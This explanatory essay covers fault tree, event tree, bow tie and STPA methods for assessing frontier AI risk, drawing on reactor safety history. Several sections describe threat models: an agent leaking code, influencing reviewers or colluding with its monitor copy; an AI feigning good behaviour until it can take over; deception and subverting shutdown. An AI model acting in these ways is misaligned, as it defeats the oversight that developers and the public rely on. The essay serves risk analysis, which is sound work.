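# Fault tree and event tree analysis for frontier AI risk assessment

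## How fault trees and event trees work, and what they were built for

Engineers use fault tree analysis and event tree analysis to work out how an accident could happen and how likely it is. In a fault tree, the engineer starts from one unwanted event, such as an accidental missile launch, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In an event tree, the engineer starts from one triggering event, such as a burst pipe, and works forward through the success or failure of each safeguard to the possible outcomes. Both methods are part of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list accident scenarios and estimate the likelihood and severity of each.

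The reason to try these methods on AI is that nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes, much as nobody had statistics on reactor meltdowns in 1970. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments from the AI summit in Seoul all ask developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) to assess large-scale risks, but largely leave the method open. Developers mostly publish scores on capability tests, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues are only an input to a risk estimate. For example, a model that can write malware causes harm only if somebody uses it against a particular target and gets past the defences. Analysts can use a tree to write down those steps and put a probability on each. Some researchers have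 drawn trees with numbers for humans losing control of AI, but a 2023 review from the Centre for the Governance of AI left out both techniques as stand-alone methods.

### Fault trees

The unwanted event at the top of a fault tree is called the top event, and choosing it is harder than it seems. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, gives the example of a lawnmower, whose manufacturer may do better to choose an event as narrow as the loss of the nut that holds the blade than the more obvious "injury to the operator".

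Beneath the top event, the analyst writes its immediate causes and joins them with a gate. The gate is an OR if any one cause is enough, and an AND if the causes must occur together. In an example from Boeing's guide, an aircraft lands with a failed antiskid unit on a slippery runway in a severe crosswind. Together these conditions could send it off the runway, so they meet at an AND gate. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at basic events, which are failures that don't need to be broken down further, usually because someone has data on them.

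If the events are independent, meaning that one happening does not change the odds of another, the arithmetic takes two lines:

- AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The second formula is just the chance that not every cause stays away.

Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, either of which can cool it alone. The top event is that neither delivers water. Each pump's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed, is 0.01. Both must fail, so the gate is an AND, and the probability of the top event is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

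That figure is only right if the pumps have nothing in common. Suppose instead that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something they share: a power cable, say, or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake twice. Write C for the shared cause, with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and A and B for each pump's own faults, at 0.009 apiece. The first pump fails if A or C occurs, the second if B or C occurs. The top event is then

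(A or C) and (B or C) = C or (A and B).

The right-hand side lists the tree's two minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic failures that together cause the top event. They are C alone, and A with B. (A with C would also cause it, but that set is not minimal because C is enough by itself.) Adding the two sets' probabilities gives 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, which is eleven times the first answer. An exact calculation would subtract the probability that both sets occur at once, but here that changes the result by less than one part in ten thousand.

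Multiplying probabilities up the diagram, gate by gate, would have given 0.0001 again, because C appears under both pumps and the multiplication treats it as two independent events. Analysts therefore reduce a tree to its cut sets before calculating the probability.

Engineers call this kind of shared cause a common-cause failure, and it limits how much redundancy can reduce risk. Adding a third pump would cut the risk a hundredfold if the pumps were independent, but if the same cable feeds all three, the risk only falls from 0.0011 to about 0.0010. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) gives the general rule, which holds with or without independence: p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). In the two-pump example, once one pump has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 11 in 100, compared with 1 in 100 if the pumps were independent.

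### Event trees, and how the two fit together

An event tree branches from an initiating event. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor's main cooling fails once in ten years. The first fork is whether the backup pumps work. If they do not, the core melts, and the next fork is whether the containment building holds. Suppose it fails one time in ten. The frequency of each outcome is the frequency of the initiating event times the probability of every branch leading to it.

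| Outcome | Pumps independent | A tenth of pump failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps work | about once in 10 years | about once in 10 years |
| Pumps fail, containment holds | once in 111,000 years | once in 10,300 years |
| Pumps fail, containment fails | once in 1,000,000 years | once in 92,500 years |

Depending on one assumption about a cable, the estimated frequency of the accident is either one in a million or eleven times that. The table's one-in-ten chance of containment failure also has to be the chance given that the pumps have already failed, because whatever disabled the pumps, such as an earthquake, may have cracked the building too.

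The pump figure in the event tree came from a fault tree. A PRA combines the two methods in this way, giving each safeguard in the event tree its own fault tree, whose top event is the failure of that safeguard. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, regards this combination as the key innovation of the 1975 American reactor study.

A bow tie diagram arranges the same material around one unwanted event, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Both sides also show barriers, the safeguards that prevent the event or limit the damage. In this example, the middle event would be "core loses all cooling", with the pumps on the left and the containment on the right. If both halves are worked out in full, the left is a fault tree and the right is an event tree. Many bow ties have no numbers and only show where each barrier is.

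### From missiles to reactors

According to older documents, fault tree analysis came from missile work, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as a method that the nuclear industry developed. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, a contract document from about 1963 for the Minuteman nuclear missile, traces the idea to a launch-control safety study that Bell Telephone Laboratories completed on 15 September 1962. Boeing's later guide for aircraft designers gives the same origin, as does Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

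The Minuteman top event was a launch that nobody had ordered, which the plan's sample tree defines as at least the silo cover coming off and the first stage igniting. Three branches lead to it: something wrongly starts the launch sequence, random failures mimic the sequence, or the two combine. Seven contractors, including Boeing, each had to draw trees for the equipment they built and supply its failure rates. The plan required them to pursue every branch down to "that level where the probability of failure can be readily substantiated".

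Reactor engineers had long wanted numbers like this, but their attempts, which Wellock recounts, had mostly been embarrassing. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned one estimate of no more than one major accident in 500 years of operation, and received another that ranged from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand trillion. A few years later General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should were below one in 400 trillion, while the regulator's staff thought they were one in a thousand. Multiplying the probabilities of failures as if they were independent easily produces a figure like General Electric's, but the failures were not independent. At a West German reactor, a single manufacturing defect had disabled the shutdown relays.

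In 1972 the commission hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a study of the risk of reactor accidents. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years, some 60 people and about four million dollars. Rasmussen's team used event trees to lay out thousands of accident paths. They drew fault trees for the systems along those paths, using data on pumps, pipes and valves and on mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or about one in 200 per year for a fleet of 100 reactors. They thought these probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five in either direction.

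Officials had expected a figure nearer one in a million. According to Wellock, the far higher total surprised even Rasmussen, as did the main causes. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the giant pipe rupture that designers had spent years guarding against.

The executive summary instead emphasized comparisons with other hazards. Its charts showed the risks of reactors alongside those of air crashes and hurricanes, and it stated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill a thousand people as a meteorite was.

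### What the reviewers faulted, and what happened next

Fierce criticism led the NRC, which had taken over regulation in 1975, to appoint an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands were too narrow, though they could not say by how much. People have quoted these findings selectively ever since.

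Their best example concerns common causes. The study team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods (the rods that stop the chain reaction) all fail together. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If rods fail independently, the probability is that rate cubed, 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred also makes the other two rods fail, it is 10⁻⁶. The team had no good way to choose between these, so they took the geometric mean, 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average of the two would have been near 10⁻⁶, hundreds of times higher. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind" and would have preferred the study to state only bounds.

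Other criticisms concerned the trees themselves. Each branch allows only success or failure, but real valves can leak and fires vary in severity. No one can prove that a tree is complete. An analyst can at best give reasonable assurance that the omissions are small, and the reviewers were not persuaded that the study had done so for fires, earthquakes and accidents that people start. One of the seven, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below what operating experience alone had shown.

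Industry analysts disagreed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12. It also argued that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so both sides agreed that the study understated its uncertainty.

The NRC accepted the Lewis findings. In a January 1979 statement to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. It still backed wider use of PRA, mainly to compare accident sequences or designs.

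Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a stuck valve that operators misread, the sort of small mishap that the study had ranked above a large pipe rupture. Wellock credits the study with having identified key weaknesses behind the accident, and the accident restored the study's reputation. But one accident is a weak test of the study's estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. NRC staff had counted 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience with similar water-cooled reactors. The chance of seeing a melt in that time is about 3% if the estimate is right, and about 15% if the rate is one in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the study's range.

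The longer record, up to 2011, does not support the view that the 1975 estimate was twelve times too high. By then the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, and five cores had melted in three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). That is one accident per 4,700 reactor-years, or one core per 2,800. The comparison is rough, because the study covered two American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. Fukushima also had the same kind of failure as the pump example, since one tsunami flooded the backup power of several reactors together, and three cores melted.

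*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that NASA avoided probabilistic risk calculations for two decades after an early one put the odds of getting Apollo astronauts to the moon and back unacceptably low. NASA relied instead on qualitative methods, such as asking what happens if each part breaks, and returned to PRA only after the Challenger shuttle broke up in 1986. Apollo went on to land six crews and lost nobody in flight, but it is hard to tell from one programme whether the calculation was too pessimistic or the programme was lucky.

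### What the method needed

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the logic of the trees cannot be wrong, since it is only logic, and that the results depend entirely on what goes into the trees. They asked for adequate data, effective computing tools, enough understanding of the system's engineering to draw the trees, and a sound way to limit the scope of the analysis.

Engineers had most of this for missiles and reactors. Someone had designed every part for a purpose and could say what its failure would look like. Data on the parts existed or could be collected. Boeing's guide recommends testing small components repeatedly or looking up the operating history of similar ones, and Paté-Cornell notes that the first analysts of nuclear power plants could draw on the Navy's experience with submarine reactors. Engineers guessed when they had no data. The Lewis group defended this practice, noting that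 racetrack betting odds are also just opinions but match the results remarkably well over time. However, the group was defending guesses about single steps, made by people who had seen many such steps. Nobody on Rasmussen's team had guessed the probability of a core melt directly. The group wanted extra caution about events with which nobody had any experience, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting.

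The system was also bounded. Rasmussen's team could list every significant source of radioactivity in a plant, and they knew that however the plant failed, it could not release a large amount of radioactivity unless the fuel melted.

An advanced AI model lacks much of this. Touzet and colleagues stress that developers fit it to data rather than assemble it from parts that people designed and can interpret individually, and that they have no blueprint of its internal logic. Jackson and colleagues add that nobody can specify and bound in advance the failure modes of a general-purpose system in an open-ended setting. The Lewis group advised that analysts without enough data can still draw the tree to find out how an accident would unfold, so long as they state the limits of what they know and don't feel pressured to put numbers on things that can't be quantified.

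## Why GovAI's 2023 review left both techniques out

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed how other industries assess risk and recommended methods to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does at least as well as people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Koessler and Schuett wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Its appendix lists fault trees and event trees among the techniques they excluded. People often remember the review as a proposal to use both on AI, possibly because Koessler and Schuett did recommend some close relatives of the two techniques.

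### How they chose

They started from IEC 31010:2019, an international standard that lists common risk assessment techniques, and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biolabs. That gave them more than 100. They then excluded techniques that:

- only cover risks to the business itself, since an AI catastrophe would harm society as a whole;
- neglect rare, extreme outcomes;
- aim to make people reliable at routine tasks, because no routine task at an AGI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe if somebody did it badly;
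- come from the assessment of hardware reliability, because they expected hardware failures to matter much less for AI catastrophes.

The GovAI reviewers kept ten of the remaining techniques. They favoured those that can deal with complex interactions between events, combine the views of people with different expertise, and give some clarity about the future. They also favoured qualitative techniques because they expected the likelihood of an AI catastrophe to be especially hard to quantify, though they thought companies should at least try.

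They give the same reasons for excluding fault trees and event trees. Both are traditional hardware techniques, both overlap with techniques that they kept, and both may be too simple for catastrophes that arise from complex interactions between non-binary events. They add that such diagrams reduce the sources of a risk to yes-or-no events in linear chains, whereas technical, economic, political and social factors would all act on one another in an AI catastrophe. But their wording is mild. They thought the two techniques "on their own may be too simplistic", and that variations of them "may be very useful". (Barrett and Baum had proposed both for AI in 2017.)

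Koessler and Schuett did include some of those variations. They mention event trees as an aid to scenario analysis, in which a company imagines several futures and examines each for risks. They recommend the fishbone diagram, which they describe as a special type of fault tree. The analyst writes a risk at the head of the fish, draws categories of cause (people, equipment, methods) as the bones, and keeps asking "why?" until the answers stop being useful. They also recommend the bow tie. In one of their examples, the middle event is a model copying itself during training, the barriers on the left include access restrictions, and those on the right include tools for detecting copies.

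| Technique | Koessler and Schuett's verdict | Main limits they give |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Excluded | Binary events, linear chains |
| Event tree | Excluded, except as an aid to scenario analysis | Binary events, linear chains |
| Master logic diagram | Excluded | Same as for fault trees |
| Bayesian network | Excluded | Handles less complex interactions than cross-impact analysis |
| Fishbone diagram | Recommended | Linear chains |
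| Bow tie | Recommended | Linear chains |
| Causal mapping | Recommended | Usually gives no likelihoods |
| Cross-impact analysis | Encouraged | Complicated and slow, may neglect extreme outcomes |
| STPA | Encouraged | Complicated, no standard procedure |

### Testing the argument

The case against fault trees and event trees mostly depends on complexity. Their hardware origin is a weak reason by itself to leave them out. Koessler and Schuett note that most hardware techniques work for other things too, and Rasmussen's team included operators' mistakes in their fault trees alongside pump and valve failures.

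The Lewis group had already criticized the reactor study for treating events as binary. But an analyst can give a fork three branches instead of two, though this makes the tree much larger. Ten two-way forks make 1,024 paths, while ten three-way forks make 59,049. Koessler and Schuett also exclude master logic diagrams on the same grounds as fault trees, even though they describe these diagrams as similar to fault trees but not limited to binary events. The limit to binary events therefore can't have been the deciding reason for excluding master logic diagrams.

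Linear chains probably weren't the deciding reason either. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that the bow tie assumes a linear chain, ignores interactions between causes, consequences and barriers, and doesn't suit risks such as competition between companies. They defend it because it is simple and focuses on controls, their word for barriers. But an event tree in a PRA also focuses on barriers, since each fork is the success or failure of one. The bow tie's real advantages are that it is quick to draw, usually has no numbers, and in fuller versions includes the training and audits that keep barriers working. Omitting a shared cause, such as the cable in the pump example, makes a bow tie or a fault tree misleading, but it also gives the fault tree a wrong probability.

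"Linear" is a poor description of a fault tree, since its gates combine causes and one cause can appear on several branches. The objection from complexity is strongest for feedback loops, which a fault tree can't show directly. Suppose company A cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner, company B cuts its own testing to keep up, and A then cuts further. An analyst could write out each round as separate events, but would have to guess how many rounds there will be.

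Koessler and Schuett's treatment of Bayesian networks is more debatable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes such networks as well suited to complex causal chains, and analysts can update the probabilities as evidence comes in. Koessler and Schuett prefer cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate the probability of each event alone and then given each of the others. They consider the two techniques similar but think cross-impact analysis accounts for more complex interactions.

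Cross-impact analysis can represent loops, which a Bayesian network can't, because its matrix has one cell for A's effect on B and another for B's effect on A. Bayesian networks are better at representing events that are dangerous only when three occur together, because experts can give a separate probability for every combination of causes. In a cross-impact matrix, they consider events two at a time. But in a Bayesian network an event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated ones. Cross-impact analysis also requires many estimates, 100 for ten events. It usually relies on Monte Carlo simulation (running a model many times with random inputs), which Koessler and Schuett exclude as a stand-alone technique because it neglects low-probability risks. They acknowledge that cross-impact analysis may have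 the same weakness.

None of this makes GovAI's selection unreasonable. GovAI wanted a short, varied list for companies with little experience of risk management, and picked one technique where several were alike. Exclusion from the list is therefore weak evidence that a technique doesn't work. Other researchers have extended the trees to address the problem of complexity. For example, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes an adapted PRA that combines reasoning similar to fault and event trees with rules for how risks grow as they accumulate and spread through society.

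### Accidents in which no part fails

For complex interactions, Koessler and Schuett suggest causal mapping, which is drawing a map of how events influence one another, or system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts use STPA to look for unsafe interactions and inadequate control across a whole system, as well as failed parts, because unsafe interactions can cause an accident even if no part has failed, according to Leveson in the *STPA Handbook*.

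A presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, gives a clear example. Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and in a planned test, one pilot took aim at the plane ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. By design, the software would switch to another missile when the selected one was in a poor position, but the people running the test didn't know this. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

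Once somebody knows about the substitution, it is easy to draw as a fault tree. "Dummy missile blocked", "live missile better placed" and "software substitutes missiles" meet at an AND gate. Fault trees have long included conditions that are not failures, such as the crosswind in Boeing's runway example. But an analyst who goes through the parts asking how each could break is unlikely to think of the substitution beforehand. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) makes this complaint, giving fault tree analysis as an example of a technique that overlooks flawed requirements, bad interactions between components, and software errors.

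An STPA of the missile test would have four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is a destroyed aircraft, and the hazard is a live missile launching during a test.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, to what, and with what feedback. The pilot commands the software, and the software commands the launcher.
3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe: if it never comes, if it comes in the wrong circumstances, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. The software's launch command is unsafe if it goes to a live missile when the pilot has chosen a dummy.
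4. Ask why that could happen. The pilot may have the wrong idea of what the software does, or its designers may have thought only about combat.

In step 3 of STPA, the analyst reaches the dangerous command without assuming that anything is broken. This is an advantage, but experts disagree about its size. Koessler and Schuett report that STPA's inventors say it finds more causes than other techniques, while other experts think it may just find different ones. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to start with a bow tie and use STPA to expand on complex issues, because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply.

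### STPA applied to frontier AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tried STPA on three kinds of AI system: an early warning system that uses linear regression, an automated insulin injector, and image generators. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to a frontier system, using a scenario from an earlier sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the scenario, an AI company has a language-model agent running research experiments with access to confidential code, and doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. The threat is that the agent might send the code outside the company, so other models and human auditors check its work.

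Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then followed one of each through the analysis. He drew the commands and feedback between the agent, its monitors, the auditors and the staff responsible for the safeguards, and asked how each command could be unsafe. He worked out detailed scenarios for four of the unsafe commands. In one, staff detect an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down because the research is urgent and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent has influenced a reviewer's judgement. In a third, a software bug in a safeguard goes unnoticed because nobody can confirm that the safeguard worked.

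A model test would miss a danger like the delayed shutdown, because it is caused by the company's priorities and not the model's abilities. However, Mylius compared his results with a safety case sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive. He did not draw a fault tree for the same scenario, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found similar causes. So the study is evidence that STPA can find dangers in this kind of system, but not that a fault tree would have missed them.

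In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case, a coding agent inside a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They cite the GovAI review as grounds for setting aside fault trees and event trees. They also set aside the bow tie, which is more consistent. They object that all three methods trace accidents to failed parts and assume an identifiable triggering event, while people might lose control of AI gradually.

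They used STPA with two related methods. In one, they examined developers' published safety frameworks, laws and other public documents for missing responsibilities. They found that these documents describe technical safeguards in some detail but often don't identify who is in charge of them. For example, the documents identify someone who can expand an agent's deployment but no one who can reduce it. They add that companies may have such people without having disclosed it. They also found that slow monitoring can make a sound safeguard useless, and that ordinary working habits can gradually weaken safeguards. They warn that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards.

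Neither study gives a probability for any of its scenarios, because STPA doesn't produce one. An analyst can rank scenarios by how bad the resulting loss would be, but can't use STPA to work out whether a scenario has a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of happening, or whether a new safeguard has halved the risk. Mylius thinks this is acceptable for frontier AI, since numbers can be unreliable for events without precedent. Carlucci and colleagues argue similarly about loss of control, because nobody has an established way to break it into steps, no catastrophe has happened yet, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature. This is a good argument against estimating an overall probability, but a weaker one against quantifying individual safeguards that people can test. An analyst could use STPA to find the scenarios and a fault tree to calculate the parts for which data exist.

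The other obstacle is the labour required. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that, if caught earlier, would probably have spared the company at least four major incidents. He expects language models to take over some of this work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes such a tool and applies STPA to it. The hazards included unlogged model calls and reports sent out with unresolved errors.

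### Which methods transfer

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineering researchers at the University of York, want AI developers to borrow more from established safety practice. But in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they expect many of its quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, which they call non-deterministic and highly uncertain. They are more hopeful about ideas such as emergence (when a system has properties that none of its parts has) and practices such as keeping a log of every hazard and the response to it.

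Feakins and colleagues' doubt applies only partly to fault trees. They don't mention fault trees, and their example is formal methods, which engineers use to prove mathematically that software meets a specification. Unpredictable behavior makes such a proof difficult, but engineers use probabilities because pumps and operators are unpredictable too. High uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is a more serious problem for a fault tree. Feakins and colleagues also see promise in an AI version of safety integrity levels, which are standard grades of how much a safeguard must reduce a risk. To show that a safeguard meets such a grade, a developer would need some estimate of how often it fails.

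Koessler and Schuett meant their exclusions to be provisional. They wrote that companies should reconsider hardware techniques if hardware becomes more critical, for instance if developers build safety mechanisms into chips, use one AI system to keep another dangerous one in check, or make AI part of critical infrastructure. They said the same of human reliability techniques if employees come to oversee dangerous AI systems routinely. The conditions about oversight, by AI and by employees, now largely hold, since Carlucci and colleagues, drawing on public materials from Anthropic and OpenAI, treat automated monitoring of internal agents and human audits of some cases as the normal baseline.

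Such a monitor is a barrier, and in Mylius's scenario the company tests its monitors and auditors with simulated attacks. The share of attacks a monitor misses is an estimate of its probability of failure on demand. As with the backup pumps, the company can multiply the monitor's miss rate by a human auditor's only if their mistakes are independent, and they may not be. One of the monitors is a second copy of the agent it watches, and Mylius acknowledges that the two might collude.

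## Fault and event trees drawn for loss of human control over AI

Nobody can test the whole chain of events by which people might lose control of AI, although a company can test a monitor with simulated attacks. Analysts who draw that chain as a tree therefore have to leave out the probabilities or guess many of them.

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree, ASI-PATH, for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed" AI that keeps improving its own hardware or software until it is superintelligent, a process they call takeoff. The AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

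The top event is the catastrophe, which needs both a takeoff that ends in such an advantage and unsafe actions by the AI. Each half has three conditions, and all six must hold:

- an AI can become superintelligent by improving itself;
- somebody builds a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- people fail to make the AI's goals safe;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

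Lower layers of the tree divide these conditions further. For example, a seed AI could have a new design or emulate a whole human brain, which would require scanning a brain, translating the scan and simulating the result. Many layers have a catch-all branch, such as "other seed AI". These branches make the tree nominally complete, but nobody can estimate how likely an unidentified route is.

Barrett and Baum labelled one gate in the tree "AND/OR?" because they didn't know which type to draw. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction. If any one measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, so the gate is an AND. If all four are necessary, safety fails when any one fails, so the gate is an OR. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, safety fails about 6% of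 the time with an AND gate and 94% of the time with an OR gate. Reactor engineers rarely have this problem, because they know whether one pump can cool the core.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because many of the inputs were highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have taken far more research. They still wanted the risk to be quantified, and argued that the uncertainty means only that "quantification should proceed carefully, not that it should not proceed".

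A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), also proposes event trees. One has a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which a breakthrough could occur. Dates matter because the chapter treats the risk as a race to have safety measures ready before superintelligence is. Another tree has a single fork, for whether superintelligence is possible at all. The probability at that fork only measures what people don't know, because superintelligence is either possible or it isn't, whereas a pump in a reactor study works on some days and fails on others.

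Barrett and Baum recommended getting the inputs through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability estimates where data are missing. AI experts would help draw the tree, and specialists in technology forecasting would supply the estimates. Barrett and Baum warned against averaging the estimates without thought, since an average can hide a disagreement about basic assumptions.

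### Numbers for a disagreement

One such disagreement is between Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who criticized it. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) matches Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments to three of the six conditions.

On containment, Bostrom warns that an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, but Goertzel expects it to reveal its intentions before then because lying consistently is hard. Bostrom thinks it is very difficult to give an AI human values, and Goertzel thinks it is only somewhat harder than teaching it other concepts. Bostrom also expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, while Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on the same values.

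Baum and colleagues chose probabilities that seemed to follow from each man's position and weighted them by how convincing they found him. They set the probability of each of the other three conditions to 1.

| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
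| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Multiplying down the columns gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.51 for Bostrom and 0.10 for Goertzel. The weighted figure is 0.25, and equal weights give 0.26.

Neither man supplied these numbers. Baum and colleagues say that they chose them with little effort, mainly as an illustration, and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They think 0.25 is probably too high, because they assumed that somebody will build a seed AI. They add that allowing for other experts' positions could move it almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

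The breakdown is more useful than the total. Bostrom's figure is about five times Goertzel's, mostly because they disagree about the two conditions on goals. Their dispute over containment contributes a factor of only 1.2. The authors largely sided with Goertzel on containment, partly because the AI systems of 2017 were far from able to outwit people. That reason may stop applying, but giving Bostrom's view of containment full weight would raise the total only from 0.25 to 0.30.

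They also used the tree to examine whether to confine an AI strictly. Strict confinement makes a containment failure less likely, but it may also leave the AI with fewer examples of human values to learn from, which makes unsafe goals more likely. A developer who treated the six conditions as independent would miss this trade-off.

### A bow tie with a probability of 12.8%

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) quantifies a complete bow tie. Its top event is loss of human control by 2070. Barrett and Baum had assumed that losing control was not inherently a catastrophe. On the left side of the bow tie are six threats, each with a probability of arising. Each threat has two or three barriers, and each barrier has a probability of failure on demand.

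| Threat | Probability | Barriers and their probability of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 0.15 | Isolation 0.6, limits on computing 0.4, alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.016 |
| AI seeks power and resources | 0.18 | Tests and audits 0.5, international governance 0.55, limits on computing 0.4 | 0.020 |
| AI deceives its developers | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.6, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.027 |
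| AI's values become fixed | 0.12 | Oversight of values 0.55, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.015 |
| AI subverts shutdown | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, kill switches 0.6, limits on computing 0.4 | 0.022 |
| People misuse AI | 0.10 | Access controls 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 0.025 |

(Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend.)

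The authors gave each input a low, a most likely and a high value, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation 1,000 times. Each run drew a random value for every input, multiplied the values along each path and added the six results. The median total was 12.8%, and 90% of the runs fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

Anyone can check this from the inputs in the appendix. The products above and the totals below are calculated here from those inputs and do not appear in the study.

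| Assumption | Six paths added | Six paths through an OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely inputs, independent barriers | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| Most likely inputs, barriers on each path fail together | 37.7% | 32.3% |
| Every input at its low end | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Every input at its high end | 30.1% | 26.6% |

The published median is slightly higher than the first row because the ranges for four of the threats extend further up than down.

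Adding the paths is correct only if no two threats can occur together, as the authors assume. But an AI that seeks power might well also deceive its developers and subvert shutdown. An OR gate allows for overlap between independent threats, but using one changes little here. The structure of the tree is a larger problem. Subverting shutdown is the failure of a safeguard, so it would fit better as a barrier failure on the other paths than as a separate threat. Fixed values also appear twice, as a threat on the left of the diagram and as a consequence on the right.

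Dependence between barriers matters much more. The second row keeps each barrier's failure rate the same but assumes that when the best barrier on a path fails, the others fail too, which triples the result. This assumption is extreme, but so is complete independence, since an AI that can fool its monitors can probably fool an auditor too. The authors say they assumed independence and acknowledge that linked failures could make the risk higher.

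### Why the interval is so narrow

The interval is narrow mostly because every input is drawn independently, although the paper treats the narrowness as a sign that the result is robust. In a typical run, some barriers turn out worse than expected and others better, so the errors largely cancel. If all the inputs instead err in the same direction, because the experts behind them were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, the same ranges give a 90% interval of about 6% to 23%.

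The estimates here are likely to err in the same direction. Alignment techniques and limits on computing each appear on three paths, but the simulation treats each appearance as a separate barrier with its own random value. Fixing that alone would widen the interval by only about a percentage point. The shared sources matter more, because many of the inputs come from the same few works, including a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a survey of AI researchers and reports by RAND and Gladstone AI. The appendix notes that for many of the barriers, the authors inferred the number without a direct quote to support it. They based the 0.6 for isolation partly on role-playing games in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.

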